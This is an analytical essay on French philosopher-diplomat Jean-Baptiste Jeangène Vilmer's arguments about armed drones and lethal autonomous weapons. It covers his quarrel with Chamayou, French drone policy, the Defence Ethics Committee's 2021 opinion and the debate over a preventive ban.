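# Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer on the ethics and regulation of autonomous weapons

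## Jeangène Vilmer's career and his earlier argument about armed drones

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (born 1978) is a French philosopher, jurist, political scientist and diplomat who has written about autonomous weapons since 2012. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. He thinks states should regulate such weapons through a non-binding code of conduct, and he opposes a preventive ban, which would prohibit them before anyone has used them. Much of his reasoning goes back to an earlier dispute about armed drones, which human crews fly from the ground.

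### Career and writings

Jeangène Vilmer holds doctorates in philosophy and political science, both from 2009, with a dissertation on military interventions that states justify on humanitarian grounds. He also has a master's degree in international law from McGill University in Montreal, and he returned to its law faculty from 2011 to 2013 to work on armed drones, targeted killings and military robots. He then spent three years on the policy planning staff of the French foreign ministry, where his duties covered the same subjects, according to his *Short CV* (2024). During that time he was part of the French delegation to the first three UN expert meetings on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva from 2014 to 2016.

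Jeangène Vilmer directed IRSEM, the defence ministry's research institute, from 2016 to 2022 and belonged to the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee from 2020 to 2023. He became ambassador to Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands in November 2022. Since 10 August 2026 he has been ambassador-designate to Tanzania, according to RAS-NSA, a Canadian network for strategic analysis.

For most of the time Jeangène Vilmer has written about weapons, he has worked for a state whose weapons policy he discusses. He publishes in his own name, and his articles include notes that his views do not represent any institution. He is open about the connection. He has taught officer cadets at Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, and says that working with soldiers keeps a philosopher from making factual errors.

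His main texts on autonomous weapons are these:

- December 2012: *Robots létaux autonomes*, a policy paper that he wrote at McGill and the foreign ministry's planning staff published.
- Winter 2014: *Terminator Ethics*, in the French journal *Politique étrangère*. A shorter English version followed in *Ethics and International Affairs* on 23 March 2015.
- August 2015: an opinion piece in *Le Monde* calling for limits on the use of "killer robots".
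- September 2016: an article on the Geneva debates, in the same two journals.
- June 2021: an article in *War on the Rocks*, an American defence website, on the Defence Ethics Committee's opinion.
- 2022: a book chapter on the ethics of weapons, mostly about autonomous ones.

The selected publications on his November 2024 CV include no later title on the subject, but they also omit the 2022 chapter, so the list doesn't prove that he stopped writing about it. His recent books cover the ethics of intelligence work (2023), Chinese influence operations and, in *Le Réveil stratégique* (2024), permanent war.

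### The legal and ethical background

Philosophers who write about just war separate the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from conduct in the fighting (*jus in bello*). A state with a just cause can still fight unjustly, for example by bombing a market. The decision to fight requires a legitimate authority, a just cause and a last resort, among other things. International humanitarian law (IHL) gives legal form to the rules of conduct. Distinction requires attackers to target combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Distinction is complicated because civilians lose their protection while they "directly participate in hostilities", and lawyers disagree about what that covers.

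Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. In his 2012 paper, Jeangène Vilmer pointed to a gap in this rule. It does not cover surveillance systems, so the United States' Predator drones had never been reviewed as weapons when it fitted them with Hellfire missiles after September 2001. He added that lawyers dispute whether the article binds states that are not party to the Protocol, such as the United States, Israel and India.

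Jeangène Vilmer is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges an act by its results. Deontologists, the other school of moral philosophy in the debate, hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. A deontologist may therefore object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it would kill fewer civilians than a soldier would, while a consequentialist will consider how many fewer it would kill.

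States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations dating from 2013, organises the pressure for a ban. Its members include Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Article 36, a British group named after the provision just described.

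### The quarrel with Chamayou

In 2013 the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou published *Théorie du drone*, a book attacking armed drones. Jeangène Vilmer reviewed it that December in an essay published in English as *An Ideology of the Drone* (2014). His chapter on France and the American drone precedent in Brunstetter and Holeindre's *The Ethics of War and Peace Revisited* (2018) is subtitled "A Consequentialist Response to a Polemical Critique", and the critique is almost certainly Chamayou's.

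Chamayou sees the drone as the instrument of a manhunt, in which one side searches and strikes and the other can only hide. *The Drone Penal Colony*, a review of his book, describes his contrast between the kamikaze, whose body is his weapon, and the drone pilot, who is so completely separated from the weapon that he cannot die in the attack. He thinks this separation leads to a military ethic of self-preservation in place of one of courage and sacrifice. Some of his other arguments don't depend on this theory. He points out that a missile's accuracy is no evidence that anyone chose the right target, just as a sharp guillotine does not sort the guilty from the innocent. He also says that we should compare drones with the other weapons now available for the same task, not with the bombers of 1945. And if there would have been no attack without the drone, its lower toll of bystanders has not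 saved any lives.

Jeangène Vilmer's main reply is that Chamayou's book is named after the drone but is about a policy, the CIA's programme of targeted killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. A government can carry out such killings with commandos, missiles or poison, and most drone flights are for surveillance. In Libya in 2011, French surveillance drones found fighters who were launching rockets at inhabited areas, and jets then struck them. In his view, a weapon's legitimacy depends mostly on how people use it. He calls Chamayou's criticism of "signature strikes" excellent. These strikes target unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern, while "personality strikes" target someone whose identity the attacker knows. One signature strike, in January 2010, hit 17 men whom observers had seen running and doing push-ups. Jeangène Vilmer blames the targeting policy for that strike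 and still considers the drone a precise weapon.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer makes that separation harder to maintain. Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, agrees that the moral rules stay the same whatever the weapon. But drones carry little military or political risk for the governments that use them, and he thinks this tempts governments to use them more and to loosen the rules, as the United States did. If he is right, a weapon's design affects how it is used. Jeangène Vilmer quotes an earlier version of this warning in his review and reads it as a complaint about excess. That reading is fair to Walzer's conclusion but omits his explanation of how the excess came about.

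He called the mistake he attributed to Chamayou "Chamayou syndrome" and paired it with "Terminator syndrome", the belief that drones are killer robots. Against the latter, he argued that a crew flies the drone and a human being always decides whether to strike. But he did not think automation harmless, and the abstract of *Légalité et légitimité des drones armés* (2013), his early article on the law and ethics of armed drones, identifies their growing automation as a matter for new international rules.

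Jeangène Vilmer agrees with Chamayou that drones should be judged against the alternatives, but disagrees about what those alternatives are. Chamayou compares drones with ground troops, and notes that a Hellfire missile kills within 15 to 20 metres while a hand grenade kills within three. Jeangène Vilmer replies that, without drones, the United States would never have sent infantry into Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, but would have fired Tomahawk missiles, with a lethal radius of about 30 metres, or dropped laser-guided bombs, for which he gives a blast radius of about 200 metres. The bomb figure is not quite comparable with the others, since blast reaches further than lethal effect. The geographer Derek Gregory objected in *Ideology of the drone* (2013), on his blog *Geographical Imaginations*, that helicopters and conventional aircraft also carry Hellfires, and that American special forces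 had operated in all three countries. He also thought Chamayou was a subtler writer than Jeangène Vilmer acknowledged in his review, especially on distance.

Chamayou also suggests that without drones there might have been no intervention. Jeangène Vilmer calls this historically ignorant, but argues that even if it were true, civilians would have been worse off, because the Pakistani army would have filled the gap. Between late 2008 and late 2010, Pakistan's air force dropped 10,600 bombs on 4,600 targets in the north-western tribal areas, and its army's 2009 offensive in the Swat valley killed nearly 2,000 people and displaced 3.4 million. Jeangène Vilmer draws on the political thinker Raymond Aron, who saw politics as a choice between the preferable and the detestable.

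The figures show that the Pakistani campaign was brutal, but not that drones restrained it. American drone strikes in Pakistan increased during the same years, peaking at 122 in 2010, so the army's bombing continued alongside them. Jeangène Vilmer predicts that the army would have done even more without drones, but he offers little support for this beyond its plausibility.

### Asymmetry and distance

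Chamayou calls the suicide attack the weapon of the poor and the drone the weapon of the rich. Jeangène Vilmer considers this contrast historically false, because Japan's suicide pilots flew modern fighters and al-Qaeda had Bin Laden's money. Drones were also spreading quickly. By his count, 87 countries had some kind of drone when he wrote the review, and a Chinese copy of the American Reaper sold for about a million dollars, a small fraction of the original's price. He also sees nothing wrong with asymmetry as such, since people have always found ways to kill from where the enemy cannot reach them.

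The American legal philosopher Paul Kahn, who wrote about air power after the 1999 Kosovo war, makes a more searching version of the objection. He argues that soldiers may kill one another because each puts the other at risk. Once one side runs no risk, in his view, its attacks begin to look like police work, and police may not shoot people merely for belonging to the other side. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Book review* of *Ethics of Drone Strikes* reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers Kahn's central argument mistaken but still worth thinking about.

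Jeangène Vilmer gives his fullest answer in *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), and it is largely historical. In 1139 a Church council banned the use of bows and crossbows against Christians, to little effect. A British admiral in 1901 called submarines "unfair, underhand, and damned un-British". Jeangène Vilmer concludes that reciprocal risk has never been a condition of lawful killing in war. This history refutes the idea that drones introduced something new. It is a weaker reply to Kahn, who was writing about piloted bombers and would presumably extend his doubt to many of the older cases. But it does establish that anyone who rejects drones because their crews are safe must also reject long-range artillery, cruise missiles and most modern bombing.

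He also denies that killing becomes easier with distance. The killers in Rwanda mostly used machetes, and the US Marines who shot 24 Iraqi civilians at Haditha in 2005 did so at close range. A drone crew, though far away, may watch a man for weeks and learn who his family and friends are, which a pilot passing overhead cannot do, and it stays after the strike to count the dead. Jeangène Vilmer says that drones shorten the "epistemic distance", meaning the gap in what each side knows about the other. He cites psychological studies in which drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress about as often as other pilots. The point about epistemic distance holds well for personality strikes but is much weaker for signature strikes, where the crew has watched people without finding out who they are. Signature strikes caused most of the outcry.

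### The American precedent and French practice

France bought its first Reaper drones unarmed. Chamayou asked why the purchase had caused no scandal, when a plan to import the CIA's torture techniques would have. Jeangène Vilmer answered that buying American drones does not commit a country to using them as the United States does, just as buying American cars does not commit anyone to American traffic law. Britain had armed Reapers but had not copied the CIA's use of drones, and Italy at that time flew its Reapers unarmed.

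In *When France Arms its Drones* (2015), the English version of *Quand la France armera ses drones*, he argued for arming them. French troops fighting jihadist groups across the Sahel could find a target with a drone but had to call in a jet to hit it. In one case, a drone crew identified a vehicle in open desert, but it had driven into a town by the time a jet arrived. *The French Turn to Armed Drones* (2017) adds that the jets often needed more than two hours to arrive, could not wait for a better moment, and carried 500-pound bombs that discriminate less well than a Hellfire missile. Armed drones would also free scarce aircraft for other work and protect soldiers caught in an ambush. The comparison with alternatives is far stronger here than in the Pakistani case, because France was already carrying out strikes with Mirages, so nobody has to guess what it would do without armed drones.

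He expected France to behave differently from the United States because it had fewer drones, read the law more narrowly and preferred capture. France had three Reapers in 2015, when the US Air Force was due to have 346 within a year. It did not share the broad American and Israeli reading of "direct participation in hostilities", and its special forces preferred to capture suspects. He recommended that France limit targeted killing to personality strikes against a very short list of terrorist leaders who posed an immediate and demonstrable threat, and only where the state they were in could not or would not act. He also wanted the government either to publish its targeting rules or to explain each strike afterwards. For oversight, he suggested either secret authorisation in advance or, as in Israel, an independent inquiry afterwards.

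Jeangène Vilmer's most far-reaching proposal in the 2015 article was to give armed drones to the DGSE, the French foreign intelligence service, for exceptional killings outside any recognised armed conflict, because the air force could strike only in official theatres of war. He rejected the American theory of a war without borders against al-Qaeda. He preferred to admit that the killings would be illegal and justify them as exceptions, as supporters of the 1999 Kosovo intervention did when they called it "illegal but legitimate". He wrote that such strikes must not create a precedent.

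This is the least convincing part of his case. A state that breaks a rule cannot control what precedent other states take from it. The American programme he criticises also began with high-value targets before the CIA widened its targeting, which is the slide Walzer describes. Gregory had already noted that the 2013 article assesses drones under humanitarian law and leaves out human rights law, which many critics think governs strikes outside war zones. In *Les guerres modernes au défi de l'éthique*, a 2017 interview with the magazine *Sciences Humaines*, Jeangène Vilmer does acknowledge that killing an enemy without trial is normal in war and forbidden in peace. His September 2017 article still allows for exceptional strikes outside armed conflict but no longer mentions the DGSE.

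On 5 September 2017 the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, announced that France would arm its Reaper drones. *France to arm military surveillance drones* (2017) reported her assurance that they would not become "killer robots". A poll that April had found 74% of respondents in favour of arming drones and 13% against.

Jeangène Vilmer had urged France to arm its drones, and according to his 2021 article, French armed drones have carried out strikes since December 2019. France tested flying drones from home in 2014 but decided against it. Its crews worked from the air base at Niamey in Niger, with a pilot, a sensor operator, an intelligence officer and an image analyst in each cockpit. The reasons he gives for not flying the drones from France include staffing, the strain that remote operations had put on American crews, and the army's conviction that a soldier who kills should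 run some risk himself. Jeangène Vilmer had argued against that principle.

His evidence on French practice comes largely from crew members he interviewed in 2020, while he was running a defence ministry institute. Their accounts are good evidence of how near or far the fighting felt, but judging whether French targeting kept within the limits he had proposed would require access to the strike records.

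He expected France to use armed drones sparingly, partly because it would have so few, but that reason has since weakened. The French Senate's *The Drone War* now calls for an urgent "strategic reset", nearly five years after a Senate committee first recommended a fleet of cheap, disposable drones. Army Recognition's *France Reshapes Air Force with Armed Drone Squadrons and Loyal Wingmen Strategy* describes plans by the head of the air force, General Jérôme Bellanger, for dedicated drone bombardment units and rapid, large-scale production.

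## What he and the French committee mean by an autonomous weapon

Some definitions of autonomous weapons cover munitions that armies already own, while others cover only machines that nobody has built. Jeangène Vilmer used a fairly wide definition in 2014 and helped write a very narrow one in 2021, so the same weapon can have different labels across his texts.

### Automation and autonomy

In his 2014 essay, Jeangène Vilmer distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system performs a preset action in a known, controlled environment, and the same signal always produces the same response. His examples include Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980 to defend ships at close range. He says it works on the same model as a vending machine. An autonomous system adapts to a changing environment, which makes it less predictable.

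Jeangène Vilmer (2021) adds in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomy involves an ability to learn. He counts mines as automated and says they do not need to adapt because their environment does not change. That is hard to accept, since civilians walk into minefields. It would be more accurate to say that a mine behaves the same way however much its surroundings change.

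Jeangène Vilmer sees a continuum between automation and autonomy, and one weapon can combine them, for example by moving autonomously but firing automatically. He thinks only targeting and firing matter for the debate, not navigation. Sauer, who argues for a ban, draws much the same line in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016). He adds that guns that automatically target people at borders fall into a grey area.

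The 2014 essay also uses a common scale based on the human's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack:

- **In the loop:** a human decides to fire. Armed drones and homing missiles belong here, and states accept them for attack and defence.
- **On the loop:** the weapon picks and engages targets while a human watches and can stop it. States accept this for defence against objects, as with anti-missile systems.
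- **Out of the loop:** the weapon picks and engages targets unsupervised. States accept this only for non-lethal uses against objects, such as electronic jamming.

The scale doesn't fit well with his distinction between automated and autonomous weapons. It lists anti-missile systems as "supervised autonomous weapons", but elsewhere in the essay he calls Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome automated. He warned even then that weapons could switch between modes, and by 2022 he was unconvinced by attempts to classify weapons by the human's place in the loop.

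In 2014 he defined lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapon systems that, once activated, acquire and engage targets without human interference or supervision and adapt to a changing environment. He treats the definition used by the US government and Human Rights Watch as a shorter version of his, but theirs is a little wider. It requires only that the weapon select and engage targets "without further intervention" by an operator, so it could cover a weapon that someone watches without intervening, which his would exclude.

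### Why he calls "full" autonomy a false problem

Jeangène Vilmer thinks ministries and manufacturers are wrong to describe their products as fully autonomous, because people design, program and deploy every weapon. The phrase would be correct only if machines designed and programmed other machines, which he called science fiction in 2014. He also shows that the label exaggerates what existing weapons do. The arms company BAE Systems and the Royal Air Force presented the Brimstone missile as fully autonomous, though humans set its targeting parameters and choose the area. Autonomy is only one of the settings on Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas.

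His other argument is that no army wants a weapon it cannot predict. After about thirty hearings, two French members of parliament, de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), agreed in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* that no army wants "Rambo or Terminator" in its ranks. Some of their witnesses said LAWS already existed, and others said they never could. The deputies concluded that LAWS did not exist yet but might in the medium term.

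The definitions Jeangène Vilmer cites apply from the moment of activation, so the fact that humans design and program a weapon beforehand does not resolve concerns about what happens afterwards. He largely accepts this. He concludes that the real debate is about partially autonomous weapons and how much human control they need, and he credits the campaigners with having understood this.

### His complaints about campaigners and states

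He still accuses campaigners of blurring categories. In diplomatic meetings they use neutral terms such as LAWS, but in public they speak of "killer robots", which is vague enough to include mines, missiles and armed drones. His best example is PAX's use of a 2013 poll by Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts. The poll found that most Americans opposed "totally" autonomous lethal robots, but PAX dropped the word "totally" and reported opposition to "autonomous robots".

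PAX should have kept the word, but omitting it may not have changed the meaning much, since few respondents can have been thinking of a weapon that no human had designed. They probably pictured a robot that chooses whom to kill, which is what the campaigners oppose. The charge is also stronger against slogans than against formal definitions. Human Rights Watch's definition matches the Pentagon's, and neither covers a drone whose crew decides when to fire.

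Jeangène Vilmer accuses some states, such as Japan, of doing the opposite by defining LAWS as "fully" autonomous weapons and then announcing that they have no interest in building any. He also quotes the researcher N. Marsh, who warned in 2014 that states might support a ban but set the threshold so high that the ban would cover no system they wanted. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021), the British government, for example, believes that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist" and that existing highly automated weapons should stay out of the discussion.

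But he also wanted a restrictive definition, to keep drones, missiles and missile defences out of the debate. His 2014 wording excludes them but still covers a weapon that searches for targets unsupervised.

The word "lethal" is also disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that a weapon's lethality depends on how people use it, and several states want to discuss non-lethal systems too. In *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2016), Jeangène Vilmer reads this as a tactic for moving the subject to UN bodies more favourable to a ban.

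### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have a practical reason for defining the weapons broadly. Autonomy depends mostly on software, so a remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one can look identical. Sauer points out that an army might turn one into the other by flipping a switch. A definition based on what the weapon does after activation covers both, whereas one based on a new type of machine may miss the change. The ICRC has a related concern that future autonomous weapons will develop from today's defensive systems.

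The campaigners' preferred standard, meaningful human control, follows from the same reasoning. Moyes (2016) writes in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that his organisation, Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to name what growing autonomy puts at risk. The standard requires the operator to have information about the target, the context and the likely effects, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. Sauer adds that the operator also needs time to think. He prefers this standard to the American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" because a government could decide that the appropriate level is none. But he would consider exempting systems whose only purpose is to protect people by shooting down incoming munitions.

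France objected in Geneva that the standard of meaningful human control was vague and that it contradicted full autonomy, which France considers the defining feature of a LAWS. Campaigners would agree with France that a weapon is not autonomous if a human can exercise meaningful control over it. But for Sauer, requiring meaningful control and banning autonomous weapons are "two sides of the same coin", so the standard is meant to exclude full autonomy and the contradiction is not a defect.

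The complaint about vagueness is fairer. Jeangène Vilmer makes it too, and he doubts that such a debatable notion could win the consensus a ban would need. But he also says that proportionality and last resort are just as vague, and armies apply proportionality all the time.

France has since moved a long way towards the standard. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »*, calls for "sufficient human control". This requires that people know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to use force lawfully, which is close to what campaigners had asked for. The main difference is that France says people may exercise control at various stages of a weapon's life, while Article 36 wants control over each attack.

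### France's definition and its promises

In 2016 France told the Geneva meeting that LAWS were mobile systems able to adapt to their surroundings, select a target and fire a lethal munition on their own. Its most important condition was that they have no link of communication or control with the chain of command. The English version of Jeangène Vilmer's article says that such a system acts without human "intervention or validation". The French original, *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016), has "supervision" instead of "intervention". The French word is more accurate, because France's paper excluded supervised weapons as well as remotely operated ones.

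France also argued that a weapon so cut off from its commanders would be "militarily useless". This matters for interpreting its promises never to use one. President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that he was "categorically opposed" to LAWS and that a human being had to give approval. In May 2021 Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, said that France "will always say no to killer robots", which she described as machines that act fully autonomously and escape any human control.

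Parly's promise covers only the extreme case. Macron's could go further. It would rule out any weapon that picks its own targets if he meant that a human must approve each attack, but it would rule out very little if switching the weapon on counts as the green light.

### The Defence Ethics Committee's opinion

On 10 January 2020 Parly set up the Defence Ethics Committee and asked it for an opinion on LAWS. Jeangène Vilmer was one of its 18 members, who also included generals, ministry officials, academics and a bank president. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* is dated 29 April 2021.

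The committee starts from a point close to his argument of 2014, that behind every autonomous system there is software, and behind the software there are people who set its rules. It then defines two categories:

- **LAWS** are lethal systems whose programming enables them to change their own rules of operation, especially for engaging targets, beyond the limits set for their use. They can compute a decision to act without any assessment of the situation by human command.
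- **Partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS)** are systems to which commanders, after assessing the situation, can assign critical tasks such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of space and time. They must have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders giving up their duty to assess the situation and report.

The committee classes a sea mine that reacts to a warship as merely automated. It also leaves aside low-level functions, such as holding altitude, and software that only advises a human.

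It gives four reasons for rejecting LAWS:

- They would break the chain of command.
- They would violate a French constitutional principle under which the state must be free to direct its armed forces.
- They would offer no assurance of compliance with IHL. The committee's example is an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features, a dilemma that even soldiers do not resolve the same way each time.
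- They would contradict French military ethics, which rests on honour, dignity, controlled force and humanity.

The committee extends the refusal to making and exporting LAWS, but wants research to continue, partly so that France can defend itself against other countries' LAWS. Most of its reasons concern the French state and its soldiers. When it mentions dignity, it means that of French soldiers, whereas campaigners usually mean the dignity of the people a machine might kill.

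The committee groups the benefits of PALWS as performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence. The French text, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), gives examples. Missiles flying at over five times the speed of sound, or a swarm of small armed drones, could leave too little time for people to respond. Robots could clear a route of improvised bombs, and unmanned ships could stay at sea longer than crews can.

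The committee warns that enemies may hack the weapons, that investigators may struggle to establish who was responsible for an accident, and that soldiers may trust a machine blindly or lose confidence in their own ability to take over. It also fears that leaders will use PALWS without full justification because no soldiers are in danger, a concern close to Walzer's warning about drones. It expects public acceptance to vary with the task and to be higher for defence against an attack than for targeted killing.

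Its conditions for PALWS are the "5 Cs":

- **Command:** for each mission, commanders set the target, the area, the duration and the rules of engagement. Only they may change the targets or approve new limits, even in an emergency. One PALWS may not give another a mission outside those limits without their approval.
- **Risk control:** the forces validate the system before it enters service and throughout its life, and they report back on how it performs.
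- **Compliance:** lawyers carry out a complete review whenever designers add decision-making autonomy, especially for identifying targets or opening fire.
- **Competence:** everyone from operators to strategic leaders receives training, including on the temptation to trust the machine too much.
- **Confidence:** engineers test critical functions most thoroughly where the potential impact is high and supervision is low, and France keeps control of the hardware and software.

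The committee also lists mechanisms that would let people intervene, including constant communication, location tracking, a way to abort the mission, orders confirmed by two separate means, and self-destruction if the link fails. But it offers these as options, so a weapon without a permanent link could still qualify as a PALWS.

Two passages make the distinction between PALWS and LAWS less clear. The committee says that PALWS may carry machine-learning software able to change their own rules during a mission, although this ability is supposed to be what makes a weapon a LAWS. It tries to limit the problem by insisting that the chain of command prevails and recommending that learning take place offline. It also concedes that in exceptional cases a weapon that overrode its limits might bring an advantage that commanders would accept. This concession weakens the claim that no army could want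 such a weapon.

### His examples, and the objection he raises

In his 2021 article, Jeangène Vilmer names several existing weapons that could count as PALWS. Israel's Harop and Turkey's Kargu-2 are loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find something to attack. They fit the category when they choose the target themselves, but are closer to ordinary guided weapons when an operator approves each attack. The American Sea Hunter, which he calls a drone warship, is a poor example because it is known mainly for sailing without a crew, and he had said himself that navigation was irrelevant.

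Jeangène Vilmer had called Phalanx automated, but the committee uses it to illustrate how hard it would be to assign responsibility after an accident with a PALWS.

He then asks whether France is making more realistic weapons respectable by rejecting one that nobody wants. In 2014 he had accused other states of this trick. He calls the concern legitimate but replies that the committee did not intend to legitimise anything. It wanted more rigour, because people treat autonomy as all or nothing, whereas armies will introduce it gradually. Whether a PALWS is acceptable still depends on the conditions, and the new category directs attention to the weapons that matter.

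The last part of the reply is convincing. A debate about Harop is more useful than one about the Terminator, and the 5 Cs would rule out some uses of Harop. But a definition can legitimise weapons whatever its drafters intended, and the committee's opinion also states as a principle that future refusals of LAWS, in French or international law, "should not be extended" to PALWS that remain under human command. The committee hopes to win other countries over to this view. The category therefore protects these weapons from a ban while leaving the French armed forces largely to check their own compliance.

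He also says that France's position is in line with that of its closest allies, and quotes the American directive of 2012 as another way of rejecting full autonomy. The directive requires "autonomous and semi-autonomous" weapons to allow appropriate human judgment, which implies that the United States may have autonomous ones. A Harop that picks its own target is autonomous under the American definition, but France would call it partially autonomous and say that France has renounced autonomous weapons.

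According to an annex to the French text of the opinion, a weapon the ICRC calls autonomous might count in France as only "semi-autonomous", and this difference affects how one describes some weapons already in service.

### How the definitions sort the same weapon

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a fixed area for two hours and attack any enemy air-defence vehicle it finds. Nobody supervises it after launch, and it cannot leave the area or add to its list of targets. The table shows how the different definitions classify this weapon and two others.

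| Weapon | His 2014 definition | The committee, 2021 | France, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine that explodes when it detects a warship | Automated | Automated | Automated, so outside the rules |
| Loitering munition that chooses targets inside a set area | LAWS | PALWS, acceptable under conditions | "Partially" autonomous LAWS, to be regulated |
| Munition that can change its own area or targets without approval | LAWS | LAWS, rejected | "Fully" autonomous LAWS, to be prohibited |

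The middle row explains an apparent contradiction in his work. His proposed code of conduct sets rules for using LAWS, while the committee he sat on says France must never use them. The committee means weapons that do not stay within their orders, whereas he means weapons like the loitering munition. In 2016 he even assumed that any LAWS would keep a human on the loop. Such weapons would not meet France's definition at the time or, strictly, his own from 2014.

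French diplomats soon stopped using the committee's vocabulary. By August 2021, France (2021) was dividing LAWS into "fully" and "partially" autonomous ones in a written contribution to the Geneva talks. The 2024 submission includes a proposal with six other European states that defines LAWS as systems able to select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once activated. Jeangène Vilmer had returned to a wide definition by 2022, describing LAWS as weapons that choose and engage targets on their own in a changing environment.

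## His moral and legal arguments against a preventive ban

Jeangène Vilmer's first paper on autonomous weapons, from December 2012, is much more sceptical of them than his later work. Campaigners for a ban could use several of its claims. Two years later, he argued that a total preventive ban had no serious basis.

### The sceptical paper of 2012

The paper describes a dispute over the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's aim of programming robots to obey the laws of war. In 2006 Arkin won three years of funding from the US Army's research office, and afterwards he said that with enough money he could build "ethical" lethal robots within 10 or 20 years. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, and Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist, thought this naive.

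On the technical question, Jeangène Vilmer agreed with the sceptics. He wrote that nobody can turn moral judgment or common sense into an algorithm, "neither today nor tomorrow". In his view, Arkin's supporters were roboticists who mistook the law of war for a set of unambiguous rules. The ICRC had needed about a hundred pages to explain when a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. Proportionality is harder still, because a robot might detect civilians inside a building that an officer has ordered it to destroy, but the attack could still be lawful if the military objective were important enough. He said machines could not make that judgment.

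He also considered autonomous weapons' lack of emotion a defect. He wrote that, according to studies, people who cannot feel emotion because of brain damage make poor ethical judgments and are "excessively utilitarian". This criticism is surprising because he later defended autonomous weapons on consequentialist grounds.

Jeangène Vilmer considered who could be prosecuted for a crime involving an autonomous weapon. Courts cannot deter or rehabilitate a robot. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them, or failed to prevent or punish them. But a commander could not stop a fully autonomous robot after deploying it, and could not punish it, so a court would be unlikely to find him guilty. Prosecuting a programmer or manufacturer would be fair only in cases of negligence, and intent would be difficult to prove. Jeangène Vilmer concluded that nobody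 yet had a convincing answer.

Jeangène Vilmer keeps much of this doubt in the 2014 essay, where he still writes that a machine "simply could not comprehend" the evaluation that proportionality requires. He goes further in a passage that appears only in the French version, writing that humans are better equipped than computers for the deliberation the law demands, and that it is hard to imagine these weapons ever managing it without a person constantly feeding them information. But in both versions he accepts that nobody can rule out machines one day matching humans at tasks such as recognising the wounded. By 2016 he thought that what seemed difficult to program today "might well become possible tomorrow", which is close to the reverse of his 2012 view. In 2022 he wrote that an autonomous weapon was presumably incapable of taking context into account.

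His opinion of the machines therefore moved back and forth, but he consistently opposed a ban from 2014 onwards. His opposition relies on comparing machines with humans, which does not require machines to be good judges, and on rejecting arguments that would settle the matter before anyone can make the comparison.

### Dignity and the Martens Clause

Most campaign groups, the Vatican, and philosophers such as Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow believe that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report that even if such weapons saved lives overall, it might be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". If it was, he added, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

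Jeangène Vilmer replies that people who take this view assume what they need to prove, because they do not define dignity or explain how the machine violates it. He asks why it should matter who fires if the target is lawful. He also doubts that the machine is the killer, since it has no will and only carries out steps towards a goal that someone else has set.

Jeangène Vilmer uses Hiroshima as a counterexample. He writes that Sparrow must conclude from his own principles that the atomic bombings respected their victims' dignity more than any strike by an autonomous weapon would, because people flew the bombers. He supports this with a footnote that cites Sparrow's answer to his question at a conference in Toronto on 28 March 2014 but does not quote it. He adds that Sparrow does not justify the bombings. In 2022 Jeangène Vilmer added the examples of Guernica, Dresden and Aleppo, and contrasted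 them with an autonomous strike on an enemy ship in mid-ocean that harms no civilians.

These comparisons change both who decides and how many civilians die. Someone who thinks it wrong for machines to kill can also think it wrong, for a much weightier reason, to burn a city. In his 2016 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Jeangène Vilmer suggests a better question, which he says someone could have put to Heyns: is an indiscriminate bombardment by humans always preferable to a targeted machine strike that causes far less collateral damage? Heyns could answer that both are wrong. But if the choice were between a lawful human attack and a machine attack that would kill fewer bystanders, anyone with an absolute objection to the machine would have to accept the additional deaths.

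In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow offered the explanation that Jeangène Vilmer had found missing. He drew on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we intentionally do to a person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". An attacker who asks whether someone is a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has considered the person in this way.

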